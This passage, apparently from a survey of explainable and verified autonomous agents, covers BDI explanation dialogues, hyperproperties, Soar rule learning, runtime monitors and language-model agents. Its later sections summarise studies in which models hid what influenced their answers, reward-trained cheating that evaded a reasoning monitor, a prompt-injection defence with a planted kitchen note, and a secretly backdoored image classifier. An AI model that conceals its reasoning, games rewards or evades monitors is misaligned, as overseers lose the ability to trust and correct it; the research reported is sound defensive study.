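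Dennis and Oren prove that every conversation of this kind ends, provided the program has finitely many plans with finite conditions. Each move either closes a line of questioning or leads to an earlier time point, and no move can refer to a time before the run began.

They also prove that if the two versions contain different actions at some time, there is a conversation that finds a cause of the difference. In outline, a plan determines its action, so the participants must disagree about which plan the agent selected. Either one of them doesn't know the plan, or they give the plans different precedence, or they disagree about a belief that appears in a plan's condition. A disagreement about a belief comes from a percept or from an earlier plan, and in the second case the same reasoning applies to that plan. The chain of earlier plans is finite, so it ends at an unknown plan, a difference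 in precedence or a percept.

Conversations are guaranteed to end, but the guarantee gives little indication of how long they take. Dennis and Oren calculate an upper bound on the order of g^(Tk) moves, where g is the number of beliefs in a plan's condition, T is the number of time points and k is the number of plans. They describe this as polynomial in the size of the plan library, but k is in the exponent, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of plans. For the rover, with three beliefs, 17 time points and four plans, the bound is 3⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10³² moves, while the published conversation took 12.

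The 2021 rules also leave one natural question without an answer. If the rover had never perceived safe terrain and the user asked why it didn't believe the terrain was safe, it would have to name the percept or plan that removed the belief, and there would be none. In 2022, Dennis and Oren extended the system with an exception for beliefs that were absent at the start. They also proved that every open question has a permitted reply, and added a strategy in which participants question only what they disagree with.

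The results rest on several assumptions:

- Both participants apply SimpleBDI's rules correctly to their own versions. Somebody who forgets a belief or overlooks a usable plan breaks this assumption.
- Each has a version of the whole run, whereas a visitor may have no opinion about most of the rover's beliefs.
- Neither changes its version during the conversation.
- They already know of an action on which they differ.

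In the Python implementation, the "human" is a second software agent that received different percepts, so it meets these conditions more easily than a person would. Also, the proofs cover the written rules, not the Python program. In the published rover conversation, the question about unsafe terrain and the percept that answers it are both timestamped 15, although the rules place the percept one step earlier.

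### Requiring that the user can know why

Engineers could also write a requirement for the whole system: whenever a certain outcome occurs, the person it affects has enough information to work out the cause. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, express this as a formula, which in simplified form is:

□ (outcome → there is an X such that **K** (X caused the outcome))

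**K** means "the observer knows that". An observer knows something if it is true in every run that would have looked the same to them so far.

No single run can show whether such a requirement holds. Suppose the coffee agent has money but no staff card, and goes to Ann's office whenever she is in and to the shop otherwise. A visitor who knows the program sees the agent leave for the shop on Tuesday and can conclude that Ann is out. Now suppose the programmer adds a plan for going to the shop when a colleague wants a sandwich. Nobody asks for one on Tuesday, so the log of Tuesday's run is unchanged. But the visitor can no longer tell whether the agent left because Ann was out or because a colleague wanted a sandwich, so the system no longer meets the requirement.

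A requirement that compares runs is called a hyperproperty. An ordinary temporal property, such as "the agent never pays without believing it has money", can be checked on each run separately.

Finkbeiner and colleagues use the example of an auction in which the price falls until somebody bids. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at the second time point and wins, and Bidder 1 bids one step later. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at the first time point, or at the second if the system had resolved the tie in their favour. The researchers consider three versions of the auction:

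| What Bidder 1 can see | Can Bidder 1 know why they lost? | Is Bidder 2's bidding private? |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own bids and results, and whether the auction is open | No | Yes |
| Everyone's bids as well | Yes | No |
| Instead of others' bids, a signal when the first bid arrives | Yes | Yes |

In the first version, Bidder 2 might have bid at the first time point instead of the second. That run would look the same to Bidder 1, but bidding at the second time point would then have been too late. In the third version, Bidder 1 learns from the signal how early they needed to bid, but not who won. The winner stays hidden because there are three bidders. With only two, a bidder who heard the signal before bidding would know that the other had caused it.

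*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows that whether a system counts as explainable can depend on exactly how the requirement is stated. In its example, a recruiter wants an applicant of a certain gender for a certain job. A strong requirement is that after any rejection, the applicant knows a particular combination of job and gender that would have led to an offer. A weaker one is that the applicant knows some such combination exists, without necessarily knowing which. If the recruiter's preference stays hidden, only the weaker requirement can be met.

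Even the strong requirement can produce advice that nobody can use, such as "apply as a man". Finkbeiner and Siber let engineers exclude such changes from the comparison. But a woman might want that explanation most of all, since it would show that the recruiter had discriminated against her.

Model checkers can decide whether a system with finitely many states meets such requirements, though Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber have to restrict how formulas refer to causes. Their prototype handled systems with up to several thousand states. In the worst case, the memory needed is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), and the tower gets taller as the formula nests knowledge and negation more deeply.

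The observer in these logics remembers everything they have seen and draws every conclusion that follows from it, so passing the check means that the information is available, not that anyone has worked out the answer.

### A listener who has to follow each step

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, drop the assumption that listeners draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. They use justification logic, which records a person's reason for a belief as well as the belief. An explanation is a tree of statements, with the starting points at the leaves and the claim at the root. The listener understands it only if they can justify every starting point and every step.

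Suppose the explainer tells a visitor, "Ann was out, so the agent couldn't get coffee in her office, so it went to the shop." The visitor saw Ann leave but doesn't know that Ann has to be in for anyone to use her coffee machine, so the visitor can't justify the first step. She can justify the second because she knows there was no staff card.

The logic combines reasons with a dot. If *t* is the visitor's reason for believing that Ann was out and *d* is her reason for accepting the first step, then *d·t* is her reason for believing that office coffee was unavailable. Since she has no *d*, the logic replaces *d·t* with a variable, *x*. If *e* is her reason for accepting the second step, her reason for the whole claim is *e·x*. She understands the explanation only when no variables remain. Even if she watched the agent enter the shop and has no doubt that it went there, that separate reason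 for believing the claim doesn't help her understand the explanation.

The visitor marks "Ann was out" as justified and the other two statements as not justified, so the explainer can tell that the first step is a problem, but not yet whether the second is too. It can explain the first step further or try a different explanation of the original claim. Luo and colleagues have it choose the explanation with the fewest parts that the listener might be unable to justify, and break ties in favor of the fewest steps.

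One proof shows that if the explainer knows an explanation the listener can understand, some conversation ends with the listener able to justify the claim. The proof assumes that the listener's feedback is truthful. In practice, listeners would also need to know which steps they can justify, and a listener might say she follows a step when she has only a vague idea of it.

The model also allows participants to have only true beliefs, so it can't represent the user in the rover example, who misunderstands the rover because of a false belief about the terrain. Dennis and Oren's system can represent that false belief but assumes that the user reasons perfectly, whereas this model allows for limited reasoning.

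### Explanations from a model checker

When a model checker finds that a property fails, the counterexample already explains the failure. The run with the lost wallet, for example, shows an engineer that a test for money is missing. But a counterexample includes everything that happened, so the engineer still has to work out which events mattered.

A counterexample to a requirement about knowledge needs at least two runs. To see why the first version of the auction fails, an engineer needs the run in which Bidder 1 lost and another that looks the same to Bidder 1 but in which the loss had a different cause.

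Finding no violation explains much less than finding one, because the result doesn't show which part of the program makes the property true. The property might even hold trivially. For example, an agent that never pays satisfies "the agent pays only if it believes it has money". An engineer can detect this by also checking "the agent never pays".

She can learn more by removing conditions from the program and checking it again. The repaired shop plan tests for money before the walk and again before payment. The property still holds if she removes the first test, because an agent without money has no usable plan for paying when it reaches the shop, but it fails if she removes the second. She can then explain that the test immediately before payment prevents the agent from paying when it doesn't believe it has money.

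### Putting a property into plain language

Translating a verified property into plain language can introduce errors. One example in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* is the property that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A translation that says the agent will reach its goal promises more than the proof does. Other small changes in wording can do the same:

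| Accurate translation | Misleading translation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the agent's latest action was to pay, it believes it has money | The agent pays only if it has money | A belief became a fact |
| The rover eventually believes it has reached its goal | The rover soon believes it has reached its goal | "Eventually" sets no time limit |
| The agent does not believe Ann is in | The agent believes Ann is not in | The agent may have no belief about Ann |
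| There is a particular change that the applicant knows would have led to an offer | The applicant knows that some change would have led to an offer | The applicant may not know which change |

The last mistake turns Finkbeiner and Siber's strong requirement into the weak one. A program that translates each symbol in a fixed way can avoid such errors, but its translations may be so awkward that people misread them. Engineers could test a translation by showing readers a few short runs and asking which ones break the rule. In one run, the agent might pay with an empty wallet that it believes is full. If readers think this run breaks the rule but the checker finds no violation, the readers have misunderstood what the checker proved.

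### A proof for a full agent language

None of these proofs shows that a real person understood an explanation. But a proof could settle whether an explainer for a language such as AgentSpeak always gives correct answers. It would require four things:

1. A formal definition of the whole language, including failed plans, plans with several steps, and agents that pursue several goals at once. SimpleBDI leaves these out. Dennis and Oren have described informally how to imitate some of them, but not proved that an explanation of the imitation is also correct for the original program.
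2. A definition of "contributed" that doesn't refer to the explainer's own rules, for example in terms of which changes to the agent's state would have changed its action.
3. Proofs of soundness, completeness and termination for each type of question, which a proof assistant has checked.
4. Proofs that the running explainer follows the rules in those proofs, and that the interpreter's log records the run correctly.

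Researchers should also try to prove the same properties for explainers with known faults, such as the procedure that reported a belief about a coin when the agent had only a card. If that procedure could be proved sound, the definition of soundness would be too weak.

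## How far explanation and proof reach into learned components

Suppose the coffee agent checks whether Ann is in by pointing a camera at her office window. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, labels each image "occupied" or "empty", and the BDI program turns the label into a belief. If someone asks why the agent took a pod, the explainer can answer that the agent believed Ann was in. If they ask why the agent believed that, the explainer can cite only the label, because the network has no plans or context conditions to read.

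The proof also stops at the agent's belief. It shows that the agent takes a pod only if it believes Ann is in, but puts no limit on how often that belief is wrong. Suppose the network labels an empty office "occupied" 2 per cent of the time, and the agent checks Ann's office 200 times a year when she is out. If it takes a pod whenever it believes she is in, it will take about four pods a year while she is out, without violating the property.

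Engineers can prove some things about a network, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of a particular image alters the label the network gives it. But nobody can write a formula for "an image of an office with Ann in it", so engineers have no full requirement to check the network against. They have to estimate its error rate from test images, and the estimate may not hold in different lighting or a different office.

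An agent can also compare one input with another. The Soar air-taxi agent in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* compares position readings from GPS, a laser scanner and a motion tracker. Under the agent's requirements, a sensor is reliable if its reading is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. When GPS drifts among tall buildings, the agent warns the pilot, who decides whether to stop using GPS.

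The team proved that the number of sensors counted as reliable can never be exactly one. This follows from the definition, because if GPS is close to the laser scanner, the laser scanner is also close to GPS. But the definition also counts two sensors that drift together as reliable, and a correct third sensor as unreliable.

### One explainer for each component

In 2024 Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, proposed a way to carry an explanation from one component to the next. His example is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. It has three components:

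- **Sensing and control** recognises obstacles and operates the steering and brakes.
- **Rules** handle common situations, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle.
- **A planner** handles unusual situations. It gives priority to avoiding harm to pedestrians, then to vehicles with people in them, then to empty vehicles and property.

An investigator asks why the car didn't stop. The system answers that another car was close behind and it had no alternative manoeuvre. After further questions about alternatives, the investigator learns that the system gave priority to avoiding the cars around it. The image-processing component had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person because the packages they were carrying hid them.

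The planner's priorities were right, but no other component had reported a pedestrian. An explainer that covered only the planner could describe the planner's decision faithfully and still miss the fault.

Winikoff's design therefore gives each component its own recorder and explainer. The explainer for a BDI component could use the rules for goal-plan trees, while the one for an image classifier might highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the label. The user deals with a single interface, which passes questions to the explainers and leaves out what the user already knows. When an answer depends on another component, it includes a reference to that component so that the interface can send the next question there.

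Winikoff describes this design without building it, and lists problems that somebody would have to solve first:

- **Finding the responsible component.** The system could tag each action with the component that chose it. But sensing and control might decide against stopping and call on the rules, which decide against changing lanes and call on the planner, which decides to slow down and hit the obstacle. If the interface instead sends the question to every explainer, it may get several answers or none.
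- **Explaining what the car didn't do.** The recorders would have to store the alternatives, or the explainers would have to run the components again to find out what could have produced them.
- **Choosing what to record.** A complete record could be very large, but a smaller one might omit the link between a belief and the image behind it.
- **Protecting the record.** Someone facing a lawsuit might want to alter it. Winikoff suggests encryption or separate hardware.

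Even if these problems were solved, the combined explanation would be less reliable than either part. Suppose the planner's explainer is right 99 per cent of the time and the image explainer 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer that needs both is right about 69 per cent of the time.

The explainer could test the claim about the packages by giving the image component an edited picture without them. Winikoff suggests presenting variants of an image in this way. If the component still didn't recognise a person, the packages would not be the reason, or not the only one.

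### Rules that the agent writes for itself

A Soar agent can write new rules while it runs, through a process called chunking. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the architecture's manual, describes how this works. For a Soar version of the coffee agent, the steps might be:

1. The agent can go to the kitchen or the shop, and no rule ranks them. Soar records the impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace for solving the problem.
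2. Rules in the substate look up the two prices, and one of them returns a result: prefer the kitchen.
3. Soar traces back through the rules that led to this result. It collects the facts they tested that already existed outside the substate, such as the two prices.
4. It replaces specific values with variables wherever the reasoning did not depend on them. "Kitchen" and "shop" might become any two places that sell coffee.
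5. It combines these conditions with the result into a new rule, called a chunk, and adds it to the agent's memory immediately.

The next time the agent faces such a choice, the chunk fires and no impasse occurs. ACT-R also composes rules, but Laird explains that it merges pairs that fire in succession and must learn a new rule several times before using it.

The record that Soar uses to build a chunk can also help to explain it. Soar's *explain* command lets a programmer browse the rule firings behind a chunk one at a time. In the manual's example, a chunk for moving a robot gripper has 14 conditions and two actions, and summarises five rule firings. Like XPLAIN, Soar can save the reasons for a rule as it writes the rule, but this recording is off by default and must be turned on before the agent learns.

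The record describes the occasion when the agent learned the rule. If someone asks about today's trip, a faithful answer would state that the agent used a rule it learned last week and give the reasoning behind that rule. It would be wrong to report that the agent went through that reasoning today.

The difficulty for verification is that the chunk did not exist when the checker searched the agent. Soar's manual defines a correct chunk as one that produces exactly the same results as the reasoning it replaces. If every chunk met that definition, a proof about the results of the agent's reasoning would have a good chance of surviving, although properties about intermediate steps or timing would need another check. But the manual also lists ways in which chunks can go wrong:

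- **Missing facts.** Suppose the agent lists objections to each option in the substate, and chooses the kitchen because it has listed none against it. Chunking cannot work out which outside conditions would have led to an objection, so it leaves this test out. The chunk may then send the agent to the kitchen on a day when the machine is broken.
- **Recalled facts.** If the agent retrieves the shop's price from long-term memory into the substate, the chunk does not test that price. The agent may go on preferring the kitchen after the shop becomes cheaper.
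- **Ranking rules.** Rules that rank the agent's options within the substate can affect whether the result is right. By default, the chunk does not include their conditions.
- **Chance.** If the agent made a random choice in the substate, the same reasoning might produce a different result next time. Soar detects this and discards the chunk.

### Verify again, restrict learning or watch the agent

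The most thorough response to a new rule is to verify the changed agent before it acts on the rule. Stringer and colleagues propose this for a Mars rover whose movement has become unreliable. The rover would learn a new description of the movement action, perhaps with a longer time limit. A planner would then repair the plans that use the action, and AJPF would check the result.

They suggest that engineers might skip the check if the new action achieves what the old one did, and leave the exact conditions for future work. Achieving the same result is probably not enough. A new route may take the rover to the same waypoint but pass too close to a crater, which would violate an "always" property.

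The time needed for checking depends on how many rules the agent learns. An agent that does arithmetic learned 1,263 rules under an older version of Soar's chunking, but only eight under a newer version, which produced more general rules. If each check took as long as the slowest satellite search, about 79 minutes, checking after every rule would take ten and a half hours for the eight rules and 69 days for the 1,263. Engineers could check rules in batches, but they would have to stop Soar from using a rule until its batch had passed.

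Another response is to restrict what the agent can learn. Soar's chunking is off by default, and programmers can allow it only in certain states. They can also have Soar reject chunks learned from reasoning that depended on a fact being absent from the substate, although according to the manual this prevents all learning in some agents.

Restrictions work best when a proof already covers everything the agent is allowed to learn. Suppose the coffee agent can learn only which usable plan to try first. A checker like CAN-verify explores every choice among usable plans, so if it proves an "always" property, that property holds whatever order the agent learns. The guarantee would not hold if the agent could also change the plans' context conditions.

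Engineers can also leave learning unrestricted and use runtime monitoring, which checks the agent's behaviour as it happens. Just before each payment, a monitor for the coffee agent could check whether the agent believes it has money, and block the payment if it doesn't. This works the same way whether the decision came from a programmer's plan, a chunk or a neural network. But blocking an action requires a safe alternative, such as standing still, which is possible for the coffee agent but not for an aircraft. A monitor also can't establish that an agent never gets its coffee, because the coffee might always arrive later.

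Stringer and colleagues propose a monitor that detects when actions stop working by comparing their observed effects with their expected effects. Repeated failures change an action's status from functional to suspect and then to deprecated. As written, their algorithm declares a failure as soon as the effects differ, so it would record a failure while an agent was still on its way to the shop. They also suggest a time limit, which avoids this. Their design assumes that incoming reports are correct, so a broken camera could make a working action look faulty. Where learning from failure would be dangerous, as with a drone, they recommend a controlled stop instead.

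### Language models around a BDI agent

A language model is a neural network that generates text. When one is added to a BDI agent, how much of the agent's behaviour can still be explained and formally verified depends on what the model is used for.

ChatBDI uses a language model as an interface between people and BDI agents, according to *astra-langchain4j* (2026). *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes it as a combination of language models with the classic BDI framework, based on Jason. The BDI program in such an agent can still make the decisions. If a visitor asks why the agent fetched its own card, the explainer can compute the six factors and the language model can put them into a sentence.

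The model might add a plausible reason that is not among the factors, such as price. An engineer can catch such mistakes by comparing the sentence with the factors. Mistakes in translating instructions into goals are more serious. If the model turns "don't go to the shop" into a goal of going there, the agent will go, and its explanation will accurately cite that goal even though nobody gave it to the agent.

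*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a system of this kind for training child-helpline workers. BDI rules control the structure of the conversation, and a language model generates the dialogue. The evaluation supported the claim that the system's dialogues were no worse than ones written by people. The researchers found that letting a language model control or influence the BDI rules can be difficult, and recommended combining the model with the rules instead of replacing them.

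*Contemporary Agent Technology* also describes NatBDI, in which a learned component takes part in the decision itself. Developers write plans in a restricted form of English. To select a plan, the agent uses a model trained to detect whether one statement follows from others. The agent uses it to check whether the plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs.

Anyone can read these plans and beliefs, but how the model matches a belief to a plan's condition is hidden. Suppose the condition is "a staff card is available" and the agent believes "Priya left her card on the desk". An explainer can report both sentences, but not why the model classified one as following from the other. To be safe, a checker would have to allow for either classification. The condition "the agent has money" would then guarantee nothing, since the model might classify it as true when the agent has none.

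A language model can also write plans for a BDI agent to carry out. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* lists work on generating plans for an agent's abstract goals in this way. Suppose the coffee agent has no plan for the shop, and a model writes one:

```
+!getCoffee : true <- goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop).
```

The condition `true` means that the agent can use the plan at any time. AJPF would find a run in which the agent pays without believing it has money, and the model could use this counterexample to write a better plan. Once a plan passes, the proof covers it as it would a programmer's plan, and the explainer can read its conditions. Neither the proof nor the explainer shows why the model wrote the plan that way. If someone asks the model for its reasons, the same network generates the answer, which may not describe what influenced the plan.

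### A language model that states its own reasons

If the language model makes the decisions, it receives a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, writes out some reasoning, and names an action. The reasoning reads like an explanation, but it may leave out what determined the choice.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

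They also trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most versions of the experiment its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

This is the same kind of test as changing the cleaning robot's belief about garbage and running it again. It shows that the written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, but it does not show that the reasons the model did give had no influence.

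In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found systematic contradictions in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

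Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable in one experiment and almost perfect in the other. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs and could detect only reasoning that led to a contradiction. A model that favoured the professor's answer in both versions of a question would pass Arcuschin and colleagues' test. Newer models have replaced those in both experiments, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to current systems.

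A model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it could see only that model's actions. But when the researchers used the monitor to penalise the other model during training, that model could learn to keep cheating without revealing its intentions in its reasoning. They therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

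A BDI agent can't hide its intentions from its log in this way, as long as the interpreter writes the log and the log doesn't affect the agent's decisions. A language model produces its reasoning with the same network that chooses its actions, so training that changes one can also change the other.

### Checking what the model proposes

Engineers can check the actions a language-model agent proposes without trusting the reasons it gives. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, presents a language for writing these checks as rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check, and a response such as stopping the action or asking the user. For the coffee agent, a proposed payment might trigger a rule that checks whether the wallet is empty and, if it is, stops the payment.

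In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. These results are not proofs, and the method can guarantee only that no action forbidden by a rule will go ahead, provided that every proposed action passes through the checker and the checker evaluates the rule's condition correctly. It guarantees nothing about dangers that no rule covers. The agent can easily explain a refusal by citing the rule that blocked the action, but this doesn't explain why the model proposed it.

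*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, offers a stronger guarantee against a particular attack, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the agent will read. Their system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. One language model turns the user's request into a short program, without seeing any untrusted text.
2. A second model extracts information from untrusted text, but cannot take actions.
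3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the data against written security policies.

A note in the kitchen that reads "buy ten coffees for the visitor" cannot add a purchase to the program, but it can still cause the second model to get facts wrong, such as which machine is broken. If the first model misinterprets the request, the interpreter will securely run the wrong program.

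### What a less transparent agent can do

The main argument for giving a language model more control is that it can handle situations nobody planned for. Suppose a visitor asks the coffee agent for something hot without milk or caffeine. If no plan has a matching trigger, the BDI agent can explain that clearly but can't fulfil the request. A language model might suggest mint tea and work out where to get it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* also argues that language models let agents draw richer beliefs from ordinary text and understand complex instructions.

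Restrictions can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that handle jobs such as email and banking, while an unprotected system completed 84 per cent. People who would accept the less transparent agent can argue, as London did about medicine, that reliable results matter more than an explanation of how the system reached them. For example, a rescue robot's explanation of why it had no plan for a collapsed staircase is of little use to someone trapped above it.

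The argument is strong where mistakes do little harm and someone can measure the results, as with drinks. It is weaker where failures are rare and serious, because an agent can have a high average score and still fail in these ways. An agent that completes 99 per cent of its tasks may still be unacceptable if one of its failures empties the university's bank account.

Engineers can make this choice separately for each part of the agent. They could let a language model choose the drink while a small verified program controls payment. The university would then have a proof about payments but not about whether the visitor gets mint tea, and the explanation of the drink would still depend on what the model generates about its own choice.

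### Following an explanation from input to action

To show that a mixed agent's explanation is faithful, researchers would have to test each link and then the whole chain. Take the self-driving car, whose explanation is that packages hid the pedestrian, so the car did not recognise a person, so it gave priority to the cars around it. In a simulator, they could proceed as follows:

1. **From image to belief.** Edit the packages out of the image and see whether the car now recognises a person. Then change things the explanation doesn't mention, such as the pedestrian's clothing or the background.
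2. **From belief to decision.** Restore the original image, give the planner the belief that there is a person ahead, and see whether it chooses differently.
3. **From decision to action.** Confirm that the control system carries out the new choice.
4. **The whole chain.** Edit only the original image, run the complete car again, and see whether it now avoids the pedestrian.

The last test matters because the chain as a whole can fail even when each link passes its own test. With the packages gone, the image component might recognise a person but also estimate that they are further away, so the car brakes too late. The explanation would then have left out the packages' effect on the distance estimate.

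If a language model makes the decision, researchers can plant influences in its input, as Chen and colleagues did, and check whether its explanation mentions those that change the action. They would need to repeat each run many times, as with a BDI agent that chooses at random. They should also include components with known faults, such as an image classifier that someone has secretly trained to ignore people near a certain road sign. If an explainer attributed that failure to the packages, its account would be plausible, but an engineer who acted on it would leave the fault in place.
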